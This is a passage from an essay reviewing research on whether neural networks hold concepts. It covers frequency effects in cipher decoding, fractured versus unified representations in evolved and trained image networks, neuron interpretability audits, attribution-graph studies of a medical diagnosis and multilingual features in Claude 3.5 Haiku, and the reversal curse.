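According to the argument from failure, the network plainly lacks the concept of a solved board, since anyone who had it would recognise one. Yet every training game ended on a solved board, followed by a full stop, and passed through a board one move from the solution just before that. The network handled both kinds of board correctly in its 2,998 successful test games, but it had almost certainly never seen either as a starting position.

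There are at least two possible explanations for this. The network may represent the board as solved without that representation controlling its output. In training, the token after the starting board was always a move, so the network could have learned never to put a full stop there, whatever the board. Alternatively, the network may have no representation of a solved board and may detect the end of a game from something that accompanies it. For example, the last move of any solution is always tile 12 or tile 15, because only those two tiles can leave the gap in its proper corner. If the teacher also tends to finish in the same few ways, the closing moves could be enough to prompt a full stop.

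The network's failure one move from the solution counts somewhat against the first explanation, at least in its simplest form. The correct token there was a move, so a learned rule against early full stops would not have interfered. The first explanation then needs a further assumption, that the network opens with a routine suited to scrambled boards even when the position calls for something else. That is possible, but the behaviour alone gives no reason to believe it.

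Another useful behavioural test would be to give the network a scrambled board followed by a long, wandering series of moves that the teacher would never make, ending on the solved position. A full stop at that point would suggest that the network recognises the position rather than the usual closing moves. A wrong move would be harder to interpret, because wandering games are unlike the training data.

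Researchers could learn more by examining the model's internal state. They could train probes on positions from the middle of ordinary games to identify the tile on each square, then apply the same probes to solved and nearly solved starting boards. If the probes identify those tiles correctly, the error probably arises later, when the model chooses a move. Researchers could then alter the state at the end of an ordinary game so that it encodes two tiles out of place, and check whether the model still produces the full stop. They could also take whatever part of the state encodes "solved" at the end of a game and insert it at the start of a game on a solved board.

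Retraining the network would also help distinguish between the explanations. If a handful of short games fixed its play on nearly all easy boards, including those outside the new data, then it probably already had most of what it needed and only had to apply it in new circumstances. If it improved only on the boards it was shown, the second explanation would be more plausible.

Even without these tests, the failure is more than a gap in the training data. A person who knows what a solved board looks like recognizes it whether someone laid out the tiles that way or slid them into place. The list of 16 tokens and the series of moves describe the same position. The network doesn't handle both descriptions, so it doesn't have the concept a person has. It may still have some internal representation of a solved board. There is a similar question about the street map inside a network that learned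 taxi routes through Manhattan.

### Ciphers and probable text

Large language models learn from human-written text, in which some tasks and sentences are far more common than others. *Embers of autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tested whether these differences in frequency affect five models of the period on tasks where they should make no difference. One task was to decode a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "Stay here!" becomes "Fgnl urer!". The decoder moves each letter back 13 places, regardless of the message's meaning.

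GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, decoded 51 per cent of ordinary sentences, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" It decoded only 13 per cent when the answer was a jumble of words like "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?"

McCoy and colleagues had predicted this from Bayes' rule, by which the probability of a message given the cipher text is proportional to

P(cipher text | message) × P(message)

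The first factor measures how well the message fits the letters, and the second measures how probable the message is as a piece of text. For a perfect decoder, the first factor is 1 for the correct message and 0 for every other, so the second has no effect. But a neural network's estimates are rarely that close to 0 and 1. Suppose the correct message says that some names "were chanted" for security reasons, and the model estimates the fit at 0.6 for "chanted" and 0.05 for "changed", which differs by one letter. If "changed" is fifty times more probable in that sentence, multiplying the two factors favors the wrong word by 2.5 to 0.6.

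Those numbers are only an illustration, but GPT-4 made this mistake. When the researchers replaced one word in an ordinary sentence with an improbable one, GPT-4 restored the ordinary sentence more often than it gave the correct answer. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) reports a similar mistake by a later model, GPT-4o, which decoded "udnler coptzh" with a shift of 3 as "ranker zlmqwe" instead of "rakibo zlmqwe".

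The size of the shift mattered even more. GPT-4 decoded at least half of the messages with shifts of 1, 3 and 13, the three most common in web text, and fewer than 3 per cent with any of the other 22. When it failed, it often produced a famous saying or quotation, in one case the start of Hamlet's soliloquy. Something besides frequency may also have helped at 13, which is half of 26. Shifting forwards or backwards by 13 gives the same result, so a model can't go wrong by choosing the wrong direction. Pig Latin, a children's code, gives a cleaner comparison. It moves the consonants at the start of a word to the end and adds a syllable, usually "-ay". GPT-4 got 42 per cent of sentences right in the most common version and 23 per cent in a rare one, although the two versions differ by little more than the added syllable.

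These two effects bear differently on concepts. Someone who understands shift ciphers could still write "changed" for "chanted", and McCoy and colleagues note that people, too, process probable sentences more easily. But a person who can decode a shift of 13 can usually decode a shift of 12, because the concept of a shift covers both. GPT-4's poor performance on the other 22 shifts suggests that, when it answered immediately, it relied on something learned separately for each common shift.

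Even so, GPT-4 could sometimes carry out the general procedure. In *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024) found that it scored zero on most shifts with a standard prompt, but 32 per cent on average when the prompt had it decode letter by letter in writing. McCoy and colleagues claim only that some cases are harder for the models than others, not that the models can't do them.

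Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, showed these effects less strongly but still showed them. McCoy, Yao and colleagues tested an early reasoning model, OpenAI's o1-preview, in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024). On shift ciphers, its accuracy rose from 47 per cent for the least probable messages to 92 per cent for the most probable. It also tended to write more reasoning tokens when the answer was improbable.

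On rare versions of tasks, o1-preview did much better than its predecessors. It correctly formed acronyms from the second letters of words 99.9 per cent of the time, against 100 per cent for first letters, though it used far more tokens on the second letters. The gap between common and rare versions returned on harder tasks. Given a list of words that all began with "i", the model was substantially better at sorting them in alphabetical order than in reverse. Because o1-preview dates from 2024, its scores are a poor guide to the accuracy of current models. But a bias towards familiar tasks would also explain the errors in Humanity's First Exam in which models answered the usual version of an altered riddle.

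### Failures that rarity does not explain

Rarity can't fully explain why networks fail, because they also fail on inputs that are common in training. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (Tsiokos, 2026) demonstrates this with a task simple enough to check every possible board. In each round, a network reads four records, each placing a weight in one of five slots. Only the total in slot 1 matters. This total, measured in twelfths, makes the board "low" at 12 or less, "high" at 24 or more, and "neutral" in between. A high board turns a hidden switch on, a low board turns it off, and a neutral board leaves it unchanged.

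The network has to output the probabilities that the next board will be low, neutral or high. The correct values are ½, ¼ and ¼ when the switch is off, and ¼, ¼ and ½ when it is on. So the network needs the current board's category and a memory of earlier ones, but not the totals in slots 2 to 5.

Tsiokos trained networks on the predictions alone, never on the totals. After training, a simple probe could read the slot 1 total on 97–98 per cent of test boards, up from 26–37 per cent. For the other four slots, its accuracy fell from 24–37 per cent to 5–10 per cent. A more flexible probe still recovered about 38 per cent of those totals, so the information remained but had become harder to read. In another version of the task, which required all five totals, the simple probe read them all with 88–95 per cent accuracy. Training seems to have made the information needed for the output easier to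 read, but not the rest. One would expect the same of a puzzle network that never had to recognise a solved board at the start of a game.

The networks' predictions were excellent on average, but on the worst of some specially constructed histories their probabilities were off by about 0.25 in total, the error that results from having the switch the wrong way round. Tsiokos also looked for boards that networks in a later set of runs misclassified. Out of 24,435 possible boards, three networks misclassified 58, 328 and 87. Of these 473 errors, 433 were on boards with a slot 1 total within one twelfth of 12 or 24, close to where the category changes.

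Such boards made up 2.5 per cent of low boards, 17 per cent of neutral ones and 46 per cent of high ones, or about a fifth of all training boards given how often each category came up. In other runs, Tsiokos added more boards at the cutoffs, but this did not reliably fix the errors. The errors are more likely to come from the precision these boards require than from their rarity. A network can be slightly wrong about a total of 5 and still get the category right, but the same error on a total of 12 can change the category.

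The number of errors also depended on how the networks received the totals. When Tsiokos supplied the exact totals, using a separate input for each possible value, the networks misread 0, 0 and 2 boards. When he supplied the same totals as fractions, they misread 317, 121 and 10. Other networks learned to output the totals as well as their predictions, with no connection between the two outputs, and misread 331, 725 and 637 boards. Adding a connection from the totals to the predictions reduced the errors to 117, 43 and 39. The training data was the same in each comparison, so gaps in the data can't explain the differences. Probes of small models on letter counting had similarly suggested that a model can have information without fully using it. In this experiment, making the information easier to use reduced the errors.

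It is unclear how far these findings apply to language models. The study is a single-author preprint with three runs per condition. Its networks have about 40,000 adjustable numbers and, unlike transformers, are recurrent, meaning they read their input one item at a time and carry a running summary forward. Tsiokos also examined 42 histories on which the later networks' predictions were clearly wrong, and 19 of these errors remain unexplained. The others coincided with a misread board (20) or a fault in carrying information forward (3).

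The probe results also don't show that the networks use the totals. Tsiokos tried to test this in the version that requires all five by replacing the part of the internal state that seemed to hold one total with the corresponding part from another board. In each network, between 188 and 436 of the 1,024 swaps also changed the reading for another slot, so the test couldn't determine whether the networks use the totals.

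## Two networks that draw the same picture in different ways

Block invented his conversation machine to show that two systems can behave alike while working quite differently inside. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares a real pair of such systems, two small neural networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Researchers can inspect every part of both networks.

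### A picture for every neuron

Each network draws its skull one pixel at a time. The inputs are the pixel's horizontal position *x*, vertical position *y* and distance from the centre, and the outputs are three numbers for hue, saturation and brightness. Running the network on every position gives the whole picture. Since the network takes no other inputs, the picture shows everything it does. Each neuron inside the network also produces one number per pixel, so colouring each pixel by that number shows the neuron's entire behaviour as an image. Nobody could do this for a language model, which has far too many possible inputs.

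One of the networks comes from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. A visitor picked one or more favourites from 15 pictures, and an evolutionary algorithm produced the next 15 by randomly altering the networks that drew the favourites. It changed weights and could also add neurons and connections. Visitors had no set target, and they could start from a picture that someone else had published.

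Kumar and colleagues produced the other network by gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks, which repeatedly adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. Gradient descent got stuck in all three attempts on the evolved network's irregular layout, so the researchers rearranged that network into an ordinary stack of layers that performs exactly the same computation. They then filled an identical stack with random weights and trained it for 100,000 steps to match the skull's colour at every pixel. The two skulls look the same. The networks share a layout and differ only in their weights, so gradient descent could in principle have reached the evolved weights.

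The images of the hidden neurons look very different in the two networks. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in an early layer and persists, and different neurons correspond to the overall shape, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. In the trained network, the neurons show irregular patterns, and the two sides don't match until the final output.

A network of this kind can produce symmetry very easily. Its neurons can use the function 2e^(−*x*²) − 1, which has the same value at *x* and −*x*. If later neurons receive the horizontal position only through a neuron that uses this function, the left and right sides of the image must match. The skull is slightly lopsided, so some information about left and right gets through. The trained network could use the same function, but it fitted the two sides separately.

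### Changing one weight at a time

The researchers varied one weight at a time and redrew the picture at each value. In the evolved network, one weight opens and closes the skull's mouth. Another makes it wink, which breaks the symmetry in an orderly way. In the trained network, changing any weight distorts the skull without producing a recognisable variation.

Kumar and colleagues found the same contrast with a butterfly and an apple. Changing one weight in the evolved apple network swings the stem around the top of the fruit. In the trained apple network, a weight that changes the apple's size also changes its stem. They chose examples that show both kinds of network at their best, and published the full set.

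These sweeps somewhat favour the evolved networks. Picbreeder made new pictures by altering weights at random, and people kept breeding from the results they liked. That process probably selected for networks in which changing a weight has a sensible effect, whereas gradient descent never rewarded this. The sweeps therefore test something close to what the evolved network was selected for. The images of the hidden neurons are better evidence, since they show how each network draws the skull with its weights unchanged.

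Kumar and colleagues tested whether the trained network is organised along directions that combine several neurons rather than in individual neurons. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activity varies most, but the resulting images were only slightly better organised.

For symmetry, a simple mathematical argument also counts against this suggestion. Any weighted sum of symmetrical images is symmetrical. If a layer's images were all symmetrical along some other set of directions, the images of single neurons would be symmetrical too, because they are weighted sums of those images, and they aren't. The argument doesn't extend to separate control of the mouth or the stem, which could lie along a few particular directions. The researchers also changed groups of weights in random directions, again with meaningless results, but a random direction would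 almost certainly miss the few that mattered.

### Fracture and entanglement

Kumar and colleagues say the trained networks have a "fractured entangled representation". A representation is fractured if it splits the information behind one concept into disconnected pieces, which the network uses in different contexts. The trained butterfly network, for example, encodes the left and right wings separately. A representation is entangled if things that ought to vary independently affect one another, like the size of the apple and its stem. The opposite is a "unified factored representation", which has a single mechanism for each thing and keeps independent things apart. The evolved apple network comes close. It encodes the stem and the body separately in its early layers and combines them later.

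Fracture and entanglement can occur separately. An office that keeps five copies of its address list has a fractured record of its clients, and must make five corrections when a client moves. A light switch that also turns off the fridge is entangled, even if the house has only one such switch.

Fracture is a more serious problem than entanglement when asking whether a model has concepts. Kumar and colleagues imagine a model that counts bricks with one mechanism and apples with another. It might count both perfectly and still lack a concept of counting, because nothing in it treats the two tasks as instances of the same thing. Entanglement would make a concept unreliable, since irrelevant details could disturb it, but the concept could still be there.

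They attribute the difference between the networks to the order in which each acquired its parts. The skull's ancestors became symmetrical between the 20th and 36th steps of their evolution, well before any of them looked like a skull, and all later changes built on that symmetry. Gradient descent optimized directly for the finished picture. The problem may be the fixed target rather than gradient descent itself, because when researchers in 2011 used evolution to reproduce a given Picbreeder image, the resulting networks had more neurons and connections than the originals. Freeborn (2026), in *Why Unification Is Conditional in Deep Learning*, also expects a patchwork by default, since there is little pressure to unify it once predictions are good enough.

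### From the skull to language models

The skulls prove that two networks can give the same output on every possible input and still work differently inside. They are much weaker evidence about what a language model is like inside. The trained skull network saw every pixel in training and never had to generalise, so fitting each side separately did not make its output worse. A language model sees only a tiny fraction of the texts it may have to continue, so it benefits more from a mechanism that works for many of them at once. Kumar and colleagues accept that training on many skulls, perhaps trillions, might lead a network to unify what the skulls have in common, but they did not run that experiment.

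Their evidence from large models consists mostly of pairs of similar requests with different results:

| Model | Request it handled | Request it failed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | Adding 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers | Adding 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese |
| GPT-4o | Replacing every other number in a list | Replacing every other word in a sentence |
| GPT-4o's image generator | Drawing a man's hand with an extra thumb | Drawing an ape's hand with an extra thumb |

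Each result rests on about three attempts. Kumar and colleagues call the GPT-3 case clear evidence of a fractured entangled representation, reasoning that a single procedure for adding would work the same way whatever it was adding. But the difference could arise before or after the addition, for instance if the animal words made the model more likely to write "10". A single procedure could also explain GPT-4o's mistakes with words. Asked to change "I" but leave "am" alone, it changed "am" as well, to agree with the new first word. A single procedure for finding positions would produce this error if a preference for grammatical sentences outweighed it. That would be entanglement, as the researchers also suggest, but not fracture. The generator may likewise use a single procedure to add thumbs and be worse at ape hands.

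GPT-4 did not repeat GPT-3's mistake. Kumar and colleagues reply that its internal representations may still be fractured even when its answers are correct, as they are in the network trained to draw the skull. That is possible, but it means correct answers can't count against their hypothesis. Since wrong answers have other explanations, testing the hypothesis requires evidence from inside the models.

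They cite some evidence of that kind. A transformer trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello learned to track the board internally. Later analysis found that it updated the board using many narrow rules, each for particular squares, whereas a person would apply one general rule about which discs to flip. This is good evidence of fracture in a transformer, though that transformer had learned only Othello. Studies of how language models do arithmetic have also found collections of shortcuts.

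Kumar and colleagues conjecture that language models develop several versions of arithmetic because they are trained on arithmetic and calculus at the same time, whereas schools teach arithmetic first. They also conjecture that fracture hampers creativity and further learning, and that it should be worst at the frontiers of knowledge, where training data is scarce. One could test the claim about learning by training both networks to draw a slightly different skull and seeing which learns sooner.

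The paper's October 2026 revision still presents all this as a hypothesis, and its examples from language models date from spring 2025 or earlier. Kelly and colleagues open *Humanity's First Exam* with proofs from 2026 that count against the prediction about the frontiers of knowledge. The proofs don't refute it, since a model might reach a new proof by patchwork and a lot of searching, but the best models no longer seem generally clumsy with novel material.

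### Whether capable models converge

Kumar and colleagues argue against what they call representational optimism, the belief that good internal representations develop on their own as models grow. One work they cite for this belief is *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), by Minyoung Huh and three co-authors. According to this hypothesis, models' representations grow more alike as the models become more capable, even when they are trained on different kinds of data. The name alludes to Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only shadows of real things. In this analogy, pictures and sentences are shadows of the same world, and a model that predicts either well enough should end up representing that world.

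To compare two models, Huh and colleagues give both the same set of items, or matching ones, such as photographs for a vision model and their captions for a language model. For each item *i*, they find the *k* items that lie closest to it in each model's internal space. If *A*(*i*) and *B*(*i*) are the two sets of neighbours, the similarity score is the average over all items of

|*A*(*i*) ∩ *B*(*i*)| / *k*

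which is the share of neighbours that the models have in common. If a photograph of a bridge has ten nearest neighbours in each model and three of them match, that item contributes 0.3. Better language models scored higher against vision models, which supports the hypothesis. But the scores reached only about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. With a thousand items and ten neighbours each, two unrelated models would score about 0.01, so there was real agreement, with much more disagreement around it.

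*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), by Gröger, Wen and Brbić, argues that measures of similarity tend to rise with the size of the networks, whether or not the networks have become more alike. The researchers corrected for this by comparing each score with scores obtained after shuffling the items. Most of the apparent convergence on measures of overall arrangement then disappeared. Agreement about which items are neighbours remained, even between language and vision models, but agreement about how far apart they are did not. These results give some support to a weaker hypothesis, that capable models agree about what is similar to what.

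Even the original hypothesis could be true of models full of fractures, because the score compares the states that two models reach and ignores how they reach them. The two skull networks output matching colours for each pixel, so each pixel has the same neighbours in both. Their outputs would therefore agree perfectly, even though the networks work differently inside. Two language models could likewise place the same sentences close together while each used several unrelated mechanisms to do so. The findings on convergence are therefore about how a model's concepts relate to one another, and are not direct evidence about fracture or entanglement. Agreement between models on those relations also doesn't show whether people would agree with them.

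### Neurons with one main job

The counterpart of entanglement in language models is a single neuron that responds to several unrelated things, which researchers have studied for years. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, who helped establish that finding, announced that he had misread it. His *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* reports preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B that count a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. He estimates that roughly 90 per cent of these have one main job, another 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood.

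Cammarata attributes much of the apparent mixing to how neurons develop during training. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", came to detect "diy", and eventually responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the end result might think the neuron combined unrelated things at random. He also retrained an old image-recognition network whose last layer had almost no interpretable neurons. He made some ordinary improvements to its design but kept the same size and training data, and 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer were then easy to interpret.

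The 90 per cent figure depends on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation can be ignored. A neuron for the *Titanic*, for example, is weakly active on other voyages and on steam engines. Cammarata treats the number as a rough guide. Others are less persuaded by the essay as a whole. According to a news report, *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center put researchers' understanding of the best models' inner workings at under 0.01 per cent.

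In November, Cammarata's colleagues at the company Goodfire published measurements on another Qwen model in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). They report that most neurons have either a single function or one that matters far more than the rest, while some mix unrelated functions. They also wrote short descriptions of neurons. Another model used these to predict with 95 per cent accuracy whether a neuron would be active in a given passage or in random text.

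Such descriptions mostly concern what activates a neuron. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked instead at what neurons contribute to the output. An active neuron adds a fixed list of numbers to the residual stream, scaled by how strongly it activates. One neuron in a Llama model helps produce the word "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The inputs that activate this neuron concern unrelated subjects, but its contribution is the same each time. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled.

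This is the most direct evidence against entanglement in language models, at least at the level of single neurons. It doesn't exclude entanglement in later parts of the network, which combine the contributions of thousands of neurons. The GPT-4o error with "am" could come from two neurons that each have a clear function but whose contributions compete.

Some of the dispute over Cammarata's essay is about how many neurons a model needs, which is not relevant to either fault. Tigges and colleagues silenced the weakest 92.2 per cent of activations among most of their model's neurons, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9 per cent. In reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit to 23 models and found that larger ones need a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the number per token rises from about 14,000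 to 286,000. That makes a large model laborious to study, but a computation can be well or badly organised however many neurons it uses.

Fracture is harder to rule out, because a neuron that does only one thing may not be the only neuron that does it. If a model had a hundred neurons for counting, each active only for a particular kind of object, they would all pass Cammarata's test, but the model's concept of counting would still be fractured. His image networks show how this might happen. Small ones had a single neuron for many kinds of car, while larger ones had separate neurons for particular cars. People also distinguish vans from sports cars, but they can still think of both as cars. Finding neurons for particular cars doesn't tell us whether a larger network can also represent them all as cars.

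Shone and Dunlap come closest to fracture in their work on facts. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, and most of those neurons represented concepts related to it. The model could be storing the fact several times, or many neurons could each be supplying part of a single answer. To tell these apart, researchers could find the neurons that a model needs for a fact in one wording, switch them off, and ask for the same fact in other wordings and languages. If the model still answered correctly, it would have another way to retrieve the fact. If it failed on every version but still answered correctly about other facts, the different wordings would probably depend on the same neurons.

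## A medical diagnosis traced through a disease concept

A model could answer a question about a disease without having a concept of the disease, if it had learned to connect the symptoms directly to the answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked for a disease concept in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave the model a short case report about a 32-year-old woman who is 30 weeks pregnant and has severe pain in the upper right of her abdomen, a mild headache and nausea. Her blood pressure is 162/98, and her liver enzymes are mildly elevated. They asked the model which one other symptom a doctor should ask about.

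The model's most likely answers were "visual disturbances" and "proteinuria" (protein in the urine). Both are signs of preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy involving high blood pressure. The word "preeclampsia" does not appear in the prompt.

### Two routes to the same question

The model could have arrived at its answer in either of two ways:

- symptoms → "visual disturbances"
- symptoms → preeclampsia → "visual disturbances"

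Medical texts about pregnancy often mention headaches, high blood pressure and vision problems together, so a model could learn to associate these symptoms directly, without any internal state that represents the disease. Alternatively, the headache and high blood pressure could activate a representation of preeclampsia, which then makes its other symptoms more likely answers. That representation could also help with other questions about the disease, whereas the direct association helps only with this one. Both processes give the same answer, so the output can't show which one the model used.

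In Lindsey and colleagues' attribution graph for the prompt, several features for preeclampsia were active. Some respond most strongly to the word itself, some to discussions of its symptoms, and others to any discussion of the condition. The pregnancy features contributed most to these preeclampsia features, followed by the blood pressure features. The preeclampsia features in turn contributed to features for visual problems and protein in the urine. Features for a rival diagnosis, disorders of the gallbladder and bile ducts, were also active.

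The researchers then suppressed the preeclampsia features. The features for its other symptoms switched off, and the model's leading suggestion became decreased appetite, a common symptom of gallbladder disease. If the model had gone straight from the patient's symptoms to "visual disturbances", suppressing the disease features should have made little difference. The new answer is stronger evidence than the loss of the old one, because random damage to a network can spoil an answer for many reasons but is unlikely to produce one that fits the runner-up diagnosis.

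Another case was less clear. The patient had fatigue, worsening breathlessness and swollen ankles, and the model sensibly suggested asking about chest pain. Features for heart failure received input from the breathlessness and swollen ankles. But the answer also depended on features for acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart, which received only weak input from the listed symptoms. Lindsey and colleagues could not tell whether the model was comparing the two diagnoses.

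Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, explain why a doctor should care about this difference. A model could score 95 per cent on a test of diagnosis while relying heavily on shortcuts, and these may not work for unusual patients, the ones a doctor is most likely to consult it about. Questions about chest pain and eyesight are both good, but only the eyesight question comes with good evidence that the model reached it through its concept of the disease.

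### Dallas, Texas and Austin

In a simpler example, Claude 3.5 Haiku uses both kinds of route at once to complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin".

When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, it no longer named one. They also ran the prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas to find the model's features for California. Then, in the Dallas prompt, they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". This supports the two-step account more strongly than suppression alone, because the account predicts that particular answer.

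But the graph also contained direct connections from Dallas to Austin that bypassed Texas. This shortcut and the two-step route through Texas support the same answer. If they supported different cities, the answer would depend on which route was stronger, and a model could work out the right state and still name the wrong capital. So the answer "Austin" on its own is poor evidence that the model used the two-step route, but the shortcut doesn't rule that route out.

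### The same features in three languages

If a feature stands for a concept and not just a word, it should also be active when the text is in another language. Lindsey and colleagues asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features in the groups they considered multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts. Only 10 of the 27 remained in all three graphs after the researchers removed minor contributions.

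They then changed one part of the request at a time:

| Features replaced | Replacement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "Opposite" | "Synonym", from an English prompt | A synonym of "small" in the language of the prompt |
| "Small" | "Hot", from an English prompt | The opposite of "hot" in the language of the prompt |
| The language of the prompt | Another language | An answer in the other language |

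These results count against both faults that Kumar and colleagues described. The parts of the request vary independently, so they are not badly entangled. A replacement taken from English also works in Chinese, so the model does not have a wholly separate mechanism for each language. However, the synonym features needed about four times their normal strength to change the answer, and the researchers used six times their normal strength. As with the Golden Gate Bridge feature, this is better evidence of what the features can do than of how much they normally contribute.

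The researchers also compared paragraphs with their translations. For each pair, they divided the number of features active in both versions by the number active in either. The overlap was greatest in the middle layers, and it was greater in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model. However, the shared features for "large" often had stronger connections to the English word than to its equivalents in other languages. MIT's *Like human brains, large language models reason about diverse data* (2025) describes a similar bias toward English in models trained mainly on English. Their internal states for Chinese text, and even for arithmetic and computer code, were close to those for English words.

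### Why one concept has many features

The model represented preeclampsia with a group of features, which is typical. In *Circuit Tracing*, the companion study on methods, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during". They looked for a general feature for saying "during" that was active on all twelve, but found only features that were active on some of them.

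This resembles fracture, but part of it comes from the network that researchers train to extract the features. A larger network extracts more specific features from the same language model. A specific feature can also activate in place of a general one. For example, a feature for American cities might be inactive for New York and Los Angeles because each has its own feature.

Researchers deal with this by grouping related features by hand and treating each group as a unit. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a way to automate much of this work. But grouping can make a concept look more unified than it is. Suppressing all the preeclampsia features together shows that the group matters, but not whether its members work together or each handle a different kind of case. Queloz and Beckmann think models often represent what people would call a single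 concept in several partly overlapping ways.

The language experiments are better evidence of a single concept, because features found with one prompt had the same effect in others. To test preeclampsia in a similar way, researchers could find the features active for a patient with quite different symptoms of the disease, insert them into a report that suggests gallbladder trouble, and see whether the model produces a question about eyesight.

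### What the graphs leave out

The features in an attribution graph belong to a replacement model that only approximates the original. Ameisen and colleagues tested replacements for a small 18-layer model on text where that model predicted the next token correctly but without great confidence. The best replacement chose the same token only half the time. To draw a graph for one prompt, researchers add error terms that make the replacement's output match the original's exactly, but nobody can interpret these terms or trace where they come from. In one prompt, a garbled request for malware, the error terms accounted for nearly everything on the garbled words, so researchers couldn't use the graph to explain why the model refused.

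The graphs also take as given which earlier tokens each attention head uses. When the model correctly picked option B for the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer to a feature for text that follows "(B)", but did not show how the model identified 1945 as the right year. The language example has a smaller gap of this kind, since the step from "small" to "large" happens partly through attention.

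The examples Lindsey and colleagues published are successes, and they report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They also named and grouped the features themselves, though before measuring the interventions' effects. The patient with preeclampsia had textbook symptoms, and the model dates from 2024.

Other groups have since reproduced many of the findings on small open models. A joint report from researchers at five organisations, introduced by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, describes the graphs as "execution traces". A graph can show how a model got from Dallas to Austin on one occasion, but it doesn't directly show how the model stores facts in general.

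Most of these objections do not undermine the preeclampsia result. The researchers suppressed the features in the original model, so the change to decreased appetite does not depend on the replacement model being accurate. However, we can infer little from this single case about how often the model diagnoses patients this way.

### Facts that run one way

The graphs follow connections in the direction a prompt requires. A person who knows that Austin is the capital of Texas can usually also name the state whose capital is Austin. In 2023, however, researchers found that language models often can't reverse a fact they have learned.

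Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, trained GPT-3 further on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". When the training sentences put the description before the name, the model supplied the correct name for 96.7 per cent of test prompts that gave the description. When the training sentences put the name first, it almost never did so, and the correct name was no more probable than a random one. The pattern was weaker for real facts. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79 per cent of the time, but given one of those parents, it could name the celebrity only 33 per cent of the time. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name Cruise as her son.

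Training explains much of this. When A comes before B in a sentence, training rewards the model for predicting B from A but not for predicting A from B. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves that, in a simplified model, training in one direction leaves the weights for the other direction at zero.

The models do understand reversal in some sense. Berglund and colleagues found that GPT-4 could reverse a fact when the prompt stated it. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, trained small models on invented families. After being trained on the fact that A is the father of B, the models could name A's son, which reverses the relation but keeps the names in the same order. They did much worse when the names came in the opposite order, so they had learned how "father" relates to "son"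 but could not always retrieve a stored fact starting from the second name.

Wang and Sun (2025) suggest in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* that a transformer fails to connect its representation of a person named in its input with its representation of the same person as an answer. When they replaced names made of several tokens with a single symbol for each person or thing, ordinary transformers learned to reverse facts well. If they are right, the models fail to treat a person as the same individual in both roles, and doing so seems basic to having a concept of that person.

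Developers can improve the behaviour by hiding parts of a sentence in training and making the model fill them in. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, found that this works only if the model sometimes has to predict the name that came first. Even then, the internal states for a fact and its reverse were far apart, which suggests that the model stores them separately. But the researchers measured the states from which the model produces its answers. The two directions have different answers, so a single stored fact might also lead to quite different states at that point.

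The curse is much milder in recent models. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on facts from Wikipedia. GPT-5 correctly answered 82.9 per cent of questions in the original direction and 74 per cent in reverse, counting only facts it could complete in their original context. Letting it reason first cut the gap from 9 points to 2. In multiple-choice questions, the reverse direction was no harder for any of the models. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have the two-way association but struggle to recall it.

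A multiple-choice question supplies the missing name. If a model is asked which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club and "Oasis" is among the options, it can go from Oasis to the Boardwalk, the direction it has learned. A model that reasons before answering can do the same by listing likely bands and checking each. Success in either case is therefore compatible with a connection that runs only one way.

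In the preeclampsia case, the model inferred the disease from symptoms, then inferred further symptoms from the disease. Medical texts describe common diseases in both orders, so training would reward both connections. If texts nearly always name a rare disease before describing its symptoms, a model might list those symptoms correctly when given the name but fail to identify the disease from a patient's symptoms.

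## Model concepts compared with human judgements of words and events

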